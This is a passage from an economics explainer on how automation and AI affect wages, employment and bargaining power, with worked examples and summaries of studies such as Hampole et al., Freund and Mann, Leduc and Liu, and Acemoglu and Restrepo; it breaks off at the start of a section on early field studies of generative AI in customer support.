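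This crowding may take a while to hold down pay. In a blog essay, Rahman gives the example of eighteenth-century England, where machines took over most of the spinning of yarn. Many displaced workers moved into hand-weaving, the new bottleneck, which became very profitable because factory yarn was cheap and abundant. Despite the new arrivals, weavers enjoyed a "golden age" from the 1780s to the 1810s. Power looms eventually took over weaving too.

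### When machines reach the last task

In the four-task example, suppose the machines keep improving and their rent is negligible. Once θ exceeds 1/4, the firm does best to automate three tasks and have the worker spend all day on the fourth, which she does at a quality of 1. Output is then θ³. If she leaves and a machine takes over her task, output is θ⁴, so the firm loses θ³ − θ⁴.

| Machine quality θ | Output with her | Output without her | What she adds |
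|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 0.75 | 0.422 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
| 0.90 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.073 |
| 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

The value the worker adds grows ninefold as machine quality rises from 0.25 to 0.75, then falls to zero even though output keeps rising. In the bargaining formula, her wage moves with the value she adds, so it also rises and then falls. When that value drops below her outside option, no wage would suit both sides and the job ends.

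So in this example, the worker's pay starts to fall well before the machine matches her. Gans is more cautious, writing that the wage effect becomes "less predictable" once full automation is credible, because the worker's contribution may become more valuable even as the firm's outside option improves.

In jobs with more tasks, machines have to be better before further improvement reduces what a worker adds, and the decline is more abrupt. With n tasks, what she adds peaks when machine quality reaches (n − 1)/n of the quality she achieves when she works on one task all day. For a job with 20 tasks, that is 95 percent. Her pay could rise until the machines were almost good enough to replace her, so rising pay is poor evidence that a job is safe.

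The end could also be abrupt because, as Imas points out, automating the last human task saves the firm the whole salary, while automating one task out of 20 leaves the worker on the payroll. A firm might spend $10 million to automate the last task but refuse to spend it on one of 20. One reader of the essay inferred that firms might hardly invest in automating a complex job until only one task was left, and then eliminate the job almost overnight. The focus mechanism works against this, because the worker gives all her attention to that last task.

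Autor's slides show the same break for the whole economy. As long as production still needs people for some tasks, their marginal product grows as fast as output. Once machines can do everything, a worker contributes only the value of the computing power she saves. People can still work, but their marginal product stays constant while the economy grows.

The transition to full automation might be slow. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), if the economy ends up fully automated, the share of tasks done by people shrinks very gradually in the long run. Even so, when the model includes capital accumulation, growth is explosive and long-run wages stagnate.

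Pay in the remaining jobs could be a misleading guide to workers' total income as an economy nears full automation. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models such an economy. In the model, total labour income can collapse because few jobs are left for people, even while average income in those jobs holds steady or rises.

The outlook is very different if some tasks always need people. Autor's slides summarise a 2025 paper by Jones and Tonetti in which unautomated tasks hold back the whole economy. If automation remains incomplete, labour's share of income approaches 100 percent, but growth falls back to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. Marginal Revolution's post *O-Ring Automation* cites Gans and Goldfarb's abstract as another sign that labour's share "is unlikely to collapse". This reads too much into the abstract, which describes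 how labour income can rise under partial automation but leaves open how long automation will stay partial.

### The case against adding up exposed tasks

Gans and Goldfarb also argue that exposure indices, which typically add or average scores across tasks, will overstate displacement when tasks are complements. If AI can do two of a job's four tasks, a reader of such an index might conclude that firms will need half as many workers.

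The four-task example shows what this leaves out. After automating two tasks, the firm could cut the worker to half a day and still get the original output. If it keeps her for the full day, it gets four times the original output, so her other half day is worth paying for if customers value the extra quality. If they don't, perhaps because their tax returns were already correct, the firm may cut her hours by half, and the simple arithmetic is about right. Gans and Goldfarb's criticism therefore holds only if the tasks are complementary and customers want better work.

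Exposure indices can also understate the risk to a job. Imas compares a management consultant, whose job is highly exposed but includes seven or eight complementary tasks, with a long-haul truck driver, whose job is mostly driving. Self-driving trucks that are good enough could eliminate the driver's job even if its average exposure looks moderate.

Some evidence suggests that connections between tasks affect where firms and workers use AI. Demirer and colleagues combined existing exposure ratings with data on what people use Claude for. They took the order of steps from an industry body's descriptions of business processes and, for a wider range of occupations, from a language model. AI was more likely to do a step when it also did the neighbouring ones. Among workflows with the same exposure, AI did a smaller share of the steps when the exposed ones were more scattered. These findings support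 the view that adding up tasks is misleading, but the study did not test whether workers do the remaining tasks better or earn more.

The main reply to the O-ring view is that some tasks separate easily from the rest of a job. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) describes research by Garicano, Li and Wu on weak and strong bundles of tasks. AI can take one task out of a weak bundle and leave the person with a narrower job, while the tasks in a strong bundle complement each other enough to stay together. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* argues that many jobs survive because firms buy bundles of tasks, but a firm may stop doing so once splitting the job becomes cheap enough.

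A single job can contain both kinds of task. A firm could hand an accountant's receipt-chasing to software without affecting her advice to clients, but her advice on an odd transaction might depend on having seen the accounts herself. An exposure score cannot distinguish between the two kinds, though Gans still considers it useful for deciding where to look. He recommends pairing it with records of how workers spend their time before and after adopting AI, and with measures of the quality of the tasks they keep. Such data would test the focus mechanism directly.

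## Does it matter whether automation is concentrated in a few tasks of a job?

An average exposure score also hides how evenly AI affects a job's tasks. Take a job with four tasks that each fill ten hours of a 40-hour week. Suppose AI halves the time that every task needs. Alternatively, suppose it takes over two of the tasks and is no help with the others. Either way, the worker can finish her old week's work in 20 hours, and an index of time saved would score the job at 50 percent. If she keeps working 40 hours, though, she spends them differently:

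| Hours a week | Before | AI halves the time for every task | AI removes tasks 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks 1 and 2 | 10 each | 10 each | 0 |
| Tasks 3 and 4 | 10 each | 10 each | 20 each |

If AI speeds up all her tasks equally, no task becomes a better use of her time than the others, so she has no reason to change how she divides the week. If AI takes over two tasks completely, she moves 20 hours to the tasks it cannot do.

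Being able to move effort to other tasks does not guarantee that the worker is better off. In the O-ring example, a tool that doubled her speed at all four tasks would multiply output by 16, compared with 4 when machines take over two tasks. An even spread is bad for her mainly if AI competes with her in every task instead of speeding her up. For example, a chatbot that can answer half of all customers' questions, whatever they are about, lets the firm employ fewer agents, and the agents have no other part of the job to move into.

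### A model of moving effort

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, model AI that competes with people. They contrast a customer service chatbot, which affects most of an agent's tasks, with a system that files expense reports and leaves the rest of the job alone. In their model, software can substitute for people in each task, and AI makes the software cheaper. Workers divide their time between tasks, with diminishing returns to extra time on any one of them. For an occupation within a firm, the result is approximately

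change in log employment = −A × m + B × C + effects of the firm's and the economy's growth

m = Σ ω_j ε_j

C = Σ ω_j (ε_j − m)²

Here ε_j is the fall in the log price of software for task j, and ω_j is the task's importance weight, with the weights summing to 1. The job's mean exposure is m, and its concentration, C, is the variance of exposure across tasks, which is zero if AI affects every task equally. A is positive if firms replace people with software within a task more readily than they replace one occupation's work with another's. B is positive because workers can shift their time towards the tasks that AI affects least.

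Suppose an occupation has two equally important tasks and software accounts for half the cost of each. With the other values that Hampole and colleagues use in their own illustration, A is about 0.14 and B about 0.21, which gives these changes in employment:

| Average fall in the log price of software | AI affects both tasks equally | AI affects only one task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −7% | −2% |
| 1.0 | −13% | +7% |

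In the top row, either software for both tasks gets 39 percent cheaper or software for one task gets 63 percent cheaper. Concentration helps in both rows, but employment rises only in the bottom one. This is because m grows in proportion to the improvement, while C grows with its square. The approximation is less accurate for large changes, but the researchers' simulation of the exact model shows the same pattern.

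### Estimates from résumés and job advertisements

To test the model, the researchers needed to know how individual firms were using AI. They searched online résumés for people who had built AI applications, then used a language model to extract more than a million specific uses. One JPMorgan employee, for example, worked on forecasting risk and fraud in lending. The researchers used text embeddings to match these uses to some 20,000 task descriptions from O\*NET. They counted a task as exposed to a use if the similarity between the two was in the top 5 percent of all pairs. The closest match for the lending forecasts was the credit analyst's task of preparing reports on the risk of extending credit.

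Every occupation in every firm thus gets its own mean exposure and concentration. The two often rise together, with a correlation of about 0.67, but there are clear exceptions. For example, telemarketers and sales managers have similar mean exposure to AI that automates dealings with customers, but the managers' exposure is concentrated in fewer tasks.

Hampole and colleagues looked at job advertisements because a text match cannot show whether AI replaces people in a task or helps them with it. When a task's exposure was one standard deviation higher, the share of advertised skills related to that task fell by about 2 percent over the next five years. They take this as evidence of replacement, although employers might also stop listing a skill because a tool has made it easy to learn.

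Another difficulty is that firms choose where to use AI. They may target jobs that are hard to fill, or adopt it because they are already doing well. The researchers therefore used instruments, which are outside influences on adoption that should not otherwise affect employment. The main one is whether the universities where a firm recruited in 2005–2009 later produced many AI specialists. For instance, BNY Mellon and State Street are similar financial firms, but BNY Mellon recruited mostly around Pennsylvania and New York, and State Street around Massachusetts. The researchers used the AI applications of all other firms to predict which tasks a firm's AI would affect.

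The table gives the estimated change in an occupation's employment at a firm over five years. The ranges cover different sets of controls.

| Increase of one standard deviation in | Ordinary regression | With instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Mean exposure | −5.7% to −8.7% | −10.4% to −15.6% |
| Concentration | +1.3% to +1.9% | +7.5% to +9.1% |

Hampole and colleagues' preferred estimates are −14.5 percent for mean exposure and +7.5 percent for concentration. Both signs match the model's predictions and do not change when the researchers exclude high-tech industries and the firms and universities with the most AI workers. The size of the concentration effect is much less certain, because using instruments makes the estimate several times larger. The researchers attribute this to measurement error, which pulls ordinary estimates towards zero and is likely to be severe for firms with only a few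 AI applications.

Firms that used more AI also grew faster, which raised their demand for workers in general. With instruments, one standard deviation more AI use added 6.8 percentage points to a firm's employment growth over five years. The researchers combined all three effects for each group of occupations. These are percentage changes over five years, relative to average employment growth:

| Occupations | Effect of mean exposure | Effect of concentration | Effect of employers' AI use | Total |
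|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and financial | −9.8 | +5.9 | +1.7 | −2.2 |
| Architecture and engineering | −6.6 | +2.5 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| Management | −2.1 | +1.4 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| Legal | +10.9 | −6.3 | +2.9 | +7.6 |
| Food preparation and serving | +13.3 | −6.4 | −11.4 | −4.6 |

In business and financial jobs, the concentration of exposure in a few tasks offset about 60 percent of the employment loss from mean exposure. Employment of food workers fell relative to the average even though AI barely affected their tasks, because their employers rarely used AI and grew more slowly. Since every figure is relative to the average, the table cannot show whether AI raised or lowered total employment.

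The data end in 2023 and mostly cover AI that predates generative AI. Legal jobs did well because the earlier AI had little to do with legal tasks, which is hardly true of language models. The effects of mean exposure and concentration may carry over to newer AI, but the ranking of occupations probably won't.

These are also estimates of employment, not pay. In the model, pay and employment in a job rise and fall together because a firm has to pay more to attract more people. But the model's workers are all equally skilled, so everyone with the same job at the same firm gains or loses together.

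### Winners and losers in the same job

Colleagues are good at different things. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) gives the example of two lawyers. If software takes over document processing, the one who specialises in documents tends to lose, while the one who is better with clients tends to gain.

In their model a worker's pay in an occupation is

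log wage = μ + Σ A_j s_j

where A_j is the share of working time that the occupation devotes to task j, s_j is the worker's skill at it, and μ is the same for everyone in the occupation. (There is also a random term.) When machines take over a task, its share drops to zero and the shares of the other tasks grow in proportion. Apart from any change in μ, the worker's log wage changes by

share of the automated task × (average skill at the remaining tasks − skill at the automated task)

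Suppose lawyers spend 40 percent of their time on documents and 60 percent on clients. With some invented skill levels, two lawyers who used to earn the same end up far apart:

| | Skill with documents | Skill with clients | Weighted skill before | Weighted skill after | Change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document specialist | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.20 | −15% |
| Client specialist | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.60 | +27% |

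A higher exposure score would widen the gap between the two lawyers without indicating which of them gains.

To apply this to real workers, Freund and Mann needed to know how skills vary. No dataset records people's skill at each task, so they inferred the distribution from wages and job choices. Suppose software engineers only code, while economists both code and write. If someone has done both jobs, her pay as an engineer shows her coding skill, and her pay as an economist then shows her writing skill. If she has only ever been an economist, she is probably not good enough at coding to have preferred engineering.

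The researchers grouped about 19,000 O\*NET tasks into 38 clusters and used a language model to estimate how workers in each occupation divide their time between them. Only 2 percent of occupations involve spending more than half the time on one cluster. The researchers then estimated the distribution of skills that best fits the careers of people in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979, a long-running US survey. This estimate depends on their assumptions about how people choose jobs being correct. The effects of AI that follow are simulations.

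McKay (2026) explains in *How much of your job will AI take over?* that in the 2025 version, AI completely automates "processing and analyzing records". Office workers who were especially good with records leave for other occupations and earn less. Those who are better at coordinating or dealing with customers stay and earn more. The people who gain most are those who had stayed out of these jobs because they were poor at handling records and now enter them. Average pay in the exposed occupations rises, but largely because different people now hold the jobs.

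That version held fixed the prices of what each occupation produces. In slides from June 2026 with the same title, Freund and Mann (2026) let prices adjust and automate part of every task cluster, in proportion to its exposure score from Eloundou and colleagues. In this version, moderate exposure on average raises the pay of people initially in an occupation, and high exposure lowers it. People tend to choose jobs that suit their main strengths, so a little automation lets them concentrate on those strengths, but a lot takes over the tasks they were best at.

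Gains and losses vary widely around the averages, though the slides only plot this spread and give no summary figures. The largest gains and the largest losses both occur among people who stay in highly exposed occupations. Those who gain are people whose main strength was something other than the automated tasks.

The slides describe the stayers who lose as "trapped". Pay falls both in their own occupation and in the ones they would be most likely to move to, because those rely on similar skills. In the bargaining formula, both the value of what they produce and their outside option fall. A worker in this position has little leverage over her employer, and her staying does not show that automation left her unharmed.

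The simulated effects are much smaller across the whole workforce. Average pay changes by no more than about 3 percent at any point in the wage distribution. Low earners do slightly better than high earners because AI reduces the return to analytical skills, which are most common among the well paid, and raises the return to social skills and skilled manual work.

### When AI also makes tasks easier

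*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) presents a model in which inequality falls much more. AI can automate a task or speed it up for everyone, as in other models, but it can also simplify the task, meaning it lowers the skill required.

Workers in this model have five kinds of skill (manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal), which they build up by doing tasks slightly beyond their current level. Someone who falls short of a task's requirement by d points, on a scale from 1 to 7, has her productivity in that task multiplied by

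exp(−0.044 × d²)

The figure 0.044 is an estimate from test scores, jobs and wages in the same survey that Freund and Mann used. A worker who is one point short of the requirement loses about 4 percent of productivity, while a worker who is three points short loses 33 percent. If AI lowers the requirement by one point, the worker who was three points short becomes 25 percent more productive, the worker who was one point short gains 4.5 percent, and a worker who already met the requirement gains nothing.

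What AI will be able to do is an assumption, based on ratings by several language models. In the moderate scenario, AI saves an average of 25 percent of workers' time and can automate 22 percent of tasks. The most common reduction in a skill requirement is one point. Simulating the labour market after it has fully adjusted gives the following changes:

| Scenario | Average wage | Ratio of high to low wages |
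|---|---|---|
| Moderate AI progress | +28% | −24% |
| Moderate AI progress, with adoption costs | +0.3% | −15% |

Assuming no adoption costs, the ratio between wages at the 90th and 10th percentiles falls by 13 percent if AI progress is slow and by 33 percent if it is rapid.

Including the cost of adopting generative AI removes nearly all of the average gain. To match 2024 survey data on who used the technology at work, Althoff and Reichardt estimate that adopting it costs between 22 and 28 percent of a worker's output, with the highest cost for the slowest learners. These costs will probably fall as people get used to the technology, so the long-run effect in this model should lie between the two rows.

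### Why the simulations disagree

Freund and Mann find a slight fall in wage inequality, while Althoff and Reichardt find a steep one. Simplification explains most of the difference. When Althoff and Reichardt remove it from their model, leaving only automation and augmentation, wage inequality rises slightly.

Average wages rise much more in Althoff and Reichardt's model than in Freund and Mann's because of augmentation, which adds 22 percent, and automation, which adds 8 percent. Simplification lowers the average by 3 percent, because people who do easier tasks learn less. The important assumption behind the gains is how good the AI is. Althoff and Reichardt assume that it does automated tasks 27 percent more cheaply than people. Freund and Mann consider AI that is only just good enough to take over a task, close to the "so-so technologies" of Acemoglu and Restrepo. They chose this scenario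 to examine how jobs change, and it was unlikely to produce large productivity gains.

The models also treat skills differently. In Freund and Mann's model, workers have separate skills for different kinds of task, and these never change. This lets colleagues differ a great deal, but it may exaggerate lasting losses because nobody can retrain. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, workers can learn but have only five broad skills, so someone who is good with records and bad at explaining them might have middling verbal skills. That is probably one reason automation and augmentation affect colleagues so similarly in their model.

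Whether inequality falls a lot therefore depends heavily on whether AI really simplifies work. There is some evidence from data that it does. Althoff and Reichardt measured the expertise in job advertisements with an index of specialised words like Autor and Thompson's. Before 2022, occupations that they expected AI to simplify more had no distinct trend. By early 2026, an occupation with one standard deviation more predicted simplification had seen its expertise score fall by an extra 0.4 standard deviations. But advertisements record what employers ask for, which may differ from what the work demands, and the test does not cover pay. (Wage data since 2022 are a separate matter.)

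Both models also assume competitive labour markets, so they leave out bargaining. Althoff and Reichardt's model also has no unemployment. If workers did bargain, simplification would give less skilled workers better outside options but make workers who already had the skill easier to replace.

In Althoff and Reichardt's moderate scenario, architecture and engineering is among the occupation groups with the largest growth in employment share and the largest fall in average pay. Some of that fall comes from less skilled people joining the occupation, so it overstates the loss to an experienced engineer. But she might still lose more than the model implies, because a real employer could use the new applicants as leverage when setting her pay.

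## Can automation lower pay without replacing anyone?

An employer can use a machine as leverage even if it never installs it, much as it can use a queue of applicants. Before any automation, the accountant produces 100 and earns 75, and her next best job pays 50. A vendor then offers software that could do her whole job, but badly enough that some clients would leave. After paying for the software, the firm would clear 40. The firm does better by keeping her, so it doesn't buy the software and she still produces 100. But its outside option has risen from 0 to 40, so with the surplus still split evenly, her wage falls to 55.

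This is the threat effect. Its size depends on how good the software is:

| What the firm would clear with the software | What the firm does | Her pay | Firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keeps her | 75 | 25 |
| 20 | Keeps her | 65 | 35 |
| 40 | Keeps her | 55 | 45 |
| 60 | Replaces her | 50, in another job | 60 |

Most of the fall in the worker's pay happens before the software is good enough for the firm to use. Nothing offsets that loss, because software the firm isn't using doesn't make her more productive. A survey of which firms have adopted the technology would miss this loss.

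### A labour market with robots in reserve

Leduc and Liu (2024), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, put the threat into a model of the whole economy. They start from the standard search model, in which firms and job seekers need time to find each other, and add robots that can do everything a worker does. *Robots or Workers?* (Leduc and Liu, 2020), an earlier version, sets out what happens in each period:

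1. Some jobs end, and the people who held them start looking for work.
2. Each firm with a vacancy left over from the previous period learns what a robot would cost to install there. If the cost is low enough, the firm installs one and withdraws the vacancy.
3. Firms advertise the remaining vacancies along with new ones, and some of them find a worker.
4. Each firm bargains over pay with the worker it has found.
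5. Vacancies that are still open carry over to the next period, when the firm may automate them.

If the bargaining fails, the firm is left with an open vacancy. Leaving out discounting, the value of that vacancy is

V = −κ + qE + (1 − q) × [pA + (1 − p)V′]

Here κ is the cost of advertising, q is the chance of finding a worker and E is the value of a filled job to the firm. If the firm finds nobody, it has a chance p of automating the job next period and gaining A. Otherwise it still has a vacancy, worth V′.

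Suppose an unfilled job is worth 20 to a firm and a robot doing that job is worth 60. A one in four chance of automating the job raises what the firm can expect without hiring from 20 to 30. If the firm and the worker split the surplus evenly, the worker's total pay over the life of the job falls by 5, even though three times out of four the firm would not have been able to automate.

The threat of automation can lower pay while raising employment. In Leduc and Liu's model, vacancies are costly to create, so an open one has value, and the option to automate the job adds to it. A firm therefore loses less if wage talks fail and can bargain for lower pay. The option also encourages firms to create more vacancies. Standard search models leave out the effect on bargaining because firms in them create vacancies until another one is worth nothing.

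The option to automate also changes how pay moves over the business cycle. Low unemployment in a boom normally strengthens workers' bargaining position, because they can easily find other jobs. But automating is also more valuable in a boom, which improves the firm's fallback. Wages therefore rise less than they otherwise would, and hiring fluctuates more.

To measure this, the researchers fitted the model to quarterly US data on unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity from 1985 to 2018. The ratio of vacancies to unemployment was about 40 times as volatile as real wages. When they removed automation from the model, the figure fell to about 9. Matching the 40 is weak evidence for the model, since they fitted it to the same data. The drop to 9 is more informative, but it relies on the rest of the model being right.

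Leduc and Liu also compared the threat of automation, which strengthens the employer's fallback, with a cut in the worker's share of the surplus, β, in a model without automation. The two had different effects. The lower share also dampened wages, but by much less, and some responses went the other way. For example, when people put more weight on future income, real wages fell in the model with automation and rose in the model with the lower β.

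In Leduc and Liu's preferred version of their model, firms automate only vacancies, so no robot takes a job from someone who has one. When they let firms automate filled jobs, the model fitted the data much worse. The volatility figures measure how wages respond to booms and slumps, not how far the threat of automation lowers pay on average. *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (Leduc and Liu, 2019), a short article for the San Francisco Fed, did conclude that automation contributed substantially to the fall in labour's share of income, partly by weakening workers in wage negotiations.

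### Looking for the threat in pay data

Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, tested the idea on American wages, using the Current Population Survey and an existing index of how easily machines could take over each occupation. According to Leduc and Liu, a 2018 version of the paper used survey data from 2013 and found that wages grew more slowly in the more automatable occupations, after controlling for workers' observable characteristics. Experience in an occupation also raised pay less where the threat of automation was greater. That makes sense if a firm that could automate a job has less to lose when an experienced worker leaves.

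An index of how easily jobs could be automated is better for studying the threat of automation than a count of installed machines. But the occupations that are easiest to automate have probably also lost work to actual machines and to suppliers abroad, and either loss could hold down pay even if the threat of automation didn't weaken workers' bargaining power.

*Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) has a stronger design. It uses German manufacturing data for 1997 to 2018 to estimate how much revenue an additional worker brings in at each plant, and compares this with the wage. The gap measures the employer's power over pay. Workers received 79 cents of each euro an additional worker brought in at the average plant, and 89 cents at the median plant.

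Byambasuren measured the threat of automation by each local labour market's exposure to industrial robots. Places with more robots may differ in other ways, so the measure uses exposure predicted from robot adoption in other rich European countries. For example, a region with many car plants should be more exposed if carmakers elsewhere are installing robots, whatever is happening in the region itself.

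Greater exposure to robots increased employers' power over routine workers in parts of East Germany where unions were weaker and workers could not easily look for jobs elsewhere. This is some of the best evidence for the threat effect, but it is narrow. An effect in one group of workers in one part of a country is more likely to arise by chance than one among all workers. Across German manufacturing, employers' power over pay fell after 1997, even as robots spread. Regional exposure reflects robots already in use as well as potential ones, so some of the effect may come from displaced workers competing for the remaining jobs.

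The two studies differ on unions. Arnoud found that the threat of automation lowered wages more where unions were stronger, while Byambasuren found the increase in employer power where they were weaker. The bargaining formula allows both results. When the firm's outside option rises by 20, the wage falls by β × 20, which is 16 if workers get 80 percent of the surplus but only 4 if they get 20 percent. Unionised workers therefore have more to lose, but a strong union may also remove the threat by stopping the firm from using the machine as a fallback. The studies also measure different things, since a wage can rise while the worker's share of the value she adds falls.

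The threat of automation can even raise pay. Byambasuren describes a 2023 study by Cavounidis and colleagues that looked at American teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons, when motor trucks were about to arrive. Young people avoided the occupation, and those who entered it earned more to make up for its poor prospects. A similar fear of AI could make junior accountants scarcer long before any software could replace them.

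### When pay cannot fall

The accountant kept her job because her pay could fall. If a licensing rule or a firm-wide pay scale instead held her wage at 75, the firm would keep 25 by employing her and 40 by using the software, so it would replace her.

| | Her wage can fall | Her wage stays at 75 |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm does | Keeps her | Uses the software |
| Accountant earns | 55 | 50, in her next best job |
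| Firm gets | 45 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 90 |

If her wage is fixed and the firm replaces her with software, the firm gains 15 and she loses 25. If her next job pays what she produces there, the economy loses 10. The firm uses software that is worse than she is because 25 of her pay is rent, meaning pay above what she could earn elsewhere. Replacing her saves the firm that rent, but the saving adds no output.

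*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) models automation in an economy where similar workers have the same base wage but some tasks pay more. This extra pay, called a rent, may come from bargaining, licences or social norms, or from employers paying more to motivate people. It doesn't include extra pay for specialised skill or unpleasant work. If a machine could do two tasks equally well and only one paid a rent, the firm would save more by automating that one. Automation therefore tends to remove the jobs that pay workers most relative to their skills.

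Leaving aside competition between groups of workers, the change in a group's average log wage is

(1/λ) × g − (1/λ) × δ − (R − 1) × δ

where g is the growth of output, δ is the share of the group's work that firms automate, and λ measures how easily production can switch between tasks. R is the average rent factor in the automated tasks divided by the group's average. The first two terms are the familiar productivity and displacement effects. The last one is rent dissipation. If firms automate 10 percent of a group's work, and that work paid 20 percent more than the group's average because of rents, average pay falls by a further 2 percent.

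The group bears this further loss of rents alone, because losing them doesn't make anyone cheaper to hire. Displacement, by contrast, lowers the base wage, which lets displaced workers take tasks from other groups and so spreads the harm to them.

In the competitive version of the model, automation always raises productivity, even if some workers lose. When workers earn rents, automation can lower productivity if the machines save firms little beyond those rents. Monopsony power has a similar effect. If a firm must raise everyone's pay to attract one more worker, hiring that worker costs it more than the worker's wage, so it automates too much.

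Rent dissipation should narrow pay gaps within a group of similar workers, because people in the better-paid jobs lose those jobs. Technology that rewards skill should instead widen pay gaps both within and between groups. Under rent dissipation, pay should fall most for people somewhat below the top of their group, because the lowest-paid have no rents to lose and machines may be unable to do some of the best-paid jobs. In US data for 1980 to 2016, Acemoglu and Restrepo found the largest losses from automation between the 70th and 95th pay percentiles of each group.

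High pay within a group might reflect skill that machines made less scarce, as happened to the inventory clerks, so the researchers also estimated the rent in each job more directly. They used pay differences between industries and occupations, pay losses after people lost their jobs, and quit rates, since people seldom leave a job that pays unusually well. On these measures too, groups exposed to automation moved out of high-rent jobs more than other groups did. All of the measures are imperfect, because people in well-paid industries may be better workers in ways that surveys don't record.

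On average, the jobs that automation removed had paid about 35 percent more than the workers' opportunity cost. The loss of these rents explains a fifth of the relative fall in exposed groups' wages. For the economy as a whole, the estimates are:

| Effect of automation in the US, 1980–2016 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Share of the rise in wage inequality between groups | 52% |
| Of which, through demand for labour | 42 points |
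| Of which, through lost rents | 10 points |
| Productivity gain from cost savings alone | 3% |
| Share of that gain offset by inefficient automation | 60–90% |
| Net productivity gain | 0.3–1.3% |

The productivity figures depend heavily on the assumption that rents don't shrink when a machine becomes available. If they shrink enough, as the accountant's did when her wage fell to 55, firms have no reason to install wasteful machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that the inefficiency remains as long as rents adjust only partly, and that workers did in fact move out of high-rent jobs. But counting moves between jobs misses rents that shrink while workers stay in the same job, as they would under the threat effect. Their estimate of one fifth may therefore understate how much pay workers lost through rents.

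### When the firm still needs people

A firm can threaten to replace an accountant with software that could do the whole job. If the software can do only part of the job, the threat is weaker, because the firm still needs someone for the remaining tasks. If the software's work is worthless unless someone does those tasks, the firm's only credible threat is to replace the accountant with the software and another person.

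Automation can itself supply that other person. Suppose a practice has ten accountants, and software takes over 40 percent of their work. If the practice finds no new clients, it needs only six of them. Any of the six who asks for a raise is competing with four former colleagues, who know the clients and might return for little more than 50. The practice could replace any one of the six within days, but it couldn't replace all six, so they have far more leverage if they bargain together, as they would for a union contract.

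Byambasuren explains the German results in a similar way. In the model, the firm decides how many people to employ, and separate unions bargain over the pay of routine and nonroutine workers. Because the two groups bargain separately, the threat of automation can weaken one more than the other. If they bargained jointly, workers whom a machine could replace would share the leverage of those it could not.

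The firm's threat to replace the accountant with software is also weaker if the software takes time to set up. Suppose the software would earn the firm 40 a year after costs, but setting it up took a year in which the firm earned nothing from her clients. The firm would then average 20 a year over two years, and her wage would be 65 instead of 55. She may also be the only person who knows the clients' files well enough to help set up the software.

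It is also debatable whether a threat that the firm would rather not carry out affects pay. Under the outside option principle, the accountant who produced 130 loses nothing unless the firm could clear more than 65 without her. If a machine would clear more than 80, the firm would replace her, so only machines that clear between 65 and 80 lower her pay without taking her job. When she produces 100, no machine lowers her pay without replacing her. The Austrian benefit reforms are a reason to take this objection seriously, though they provide evidence only about workers' outside options.

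Pay also depends on what workers believe the software can do. An accountant who overestimates it may accept a pay cut that her employer could not have forced on her. Her employer would find it harder to bluff her if she knew how often the software gets unusual transactions wrong.

### Technology or institutions?

Philip Lane, the chief economist of the European Central Bank (ECB), raised the threat effect in a speech in Dublin in October 2026. He said that AI's potential to replace some kinds of worker could weaken workers' bargaining power and dampen wage growth, according to WinFuture's *EZB-Chefökonom* (2026), which cites Reuters. Inflation was about twice the ECB's 2 percent target, but wages had not risen with it.

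This was a hypothesis, and Lane also said that AI had not yet changed labour-market trends. The more immediate explanation he gave was that firms were hiring few people, which leaves workers less able to demand higher pay. Scarce job offers lower a worker's outside option whether or not AI is the reason for them. American data give the hypothesis little support so far. ECB staff calculations republished by the business group EACCNY show no significant difference in wage growth since 2019 between occupations at high and low risk of AI substitution. (Evidence on monopsony power since 2022 is a separate matter.)

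In a July speech, *AI and monetary policy*, Lane (2026) also warned that AI could lead firms to shed more workers in a recession. In Leduc and Liu's model, the threat of automation is strongest in a boom. If both are right, workers would get smaller raises in booms and lose more jobs in recessions.

The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank that campaigns for stronger unions, thinks technology gets too much of the blame for slow wage growth. *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, which it published in 2024, attributes the slow growth to deliberate policy decisions that shifted power towards employers. Its examples include the decline of unions and the erosion of the federal minimum wage. On this view, the best AI policy is to strengthen workers' bargaining position in general.

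*Trends in Worker Bargaining Power* (Mengano, 2025) finds that bargaining power shifted towards firms in both the United States and France over recent decades, and that technology seems to have contributed little. The two countries have very different labour laws and minimum wages, so the similar trend makes an explanation based on American policy less convincing. Some evidence does point to technology. Byambasuren cites research by Kirov and Traina in which American plants that invested more in information technology had a wider gap between what workers added and what they earned, although this is only a correlation.

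The think tank's case is also mostly about the past. Even if earlier technology had little effect on workers' bargaining power, AI that can do much more of a job gives employers a better fallback than a word processor did.

Institutions and technology may not be separate causes. Cauvel and Pacitti (2021), in *Bargaining Power, Structural Change, and the Falling U.S. Labor Share*, argue that technological change, globalisation and other structural changes lowered labour's share of income mainly by weakening workers' bargaining power, which they measure by how much a worker loses when she loses her job. The accountant's pay cut from 75 to 55 likewise depended on both the software and the lack of a contract barring the firm from replacing her, so the whole 20 could be attributed to either.

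## What did the early field studies of generative AI find about tasks and skill?

An employer has a strong bargaining position against an expert if a novice with the right software could do the job nearly as well. Several of the first experiments with generative AI measured how far the software closed the gap between weak and strong workers, though they did not study bargaining. The software often closed much of the gap, mainly because the weakest workers improved a lot and the strongest improved little.

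### Customer support

In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 agents who answered small American businesses' technical questions by online chat. Most worked in the Philippines, for a large software company or its subcontractors. During chats, an AI tool built on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, suggested replies that agents could send, edit or ignore.

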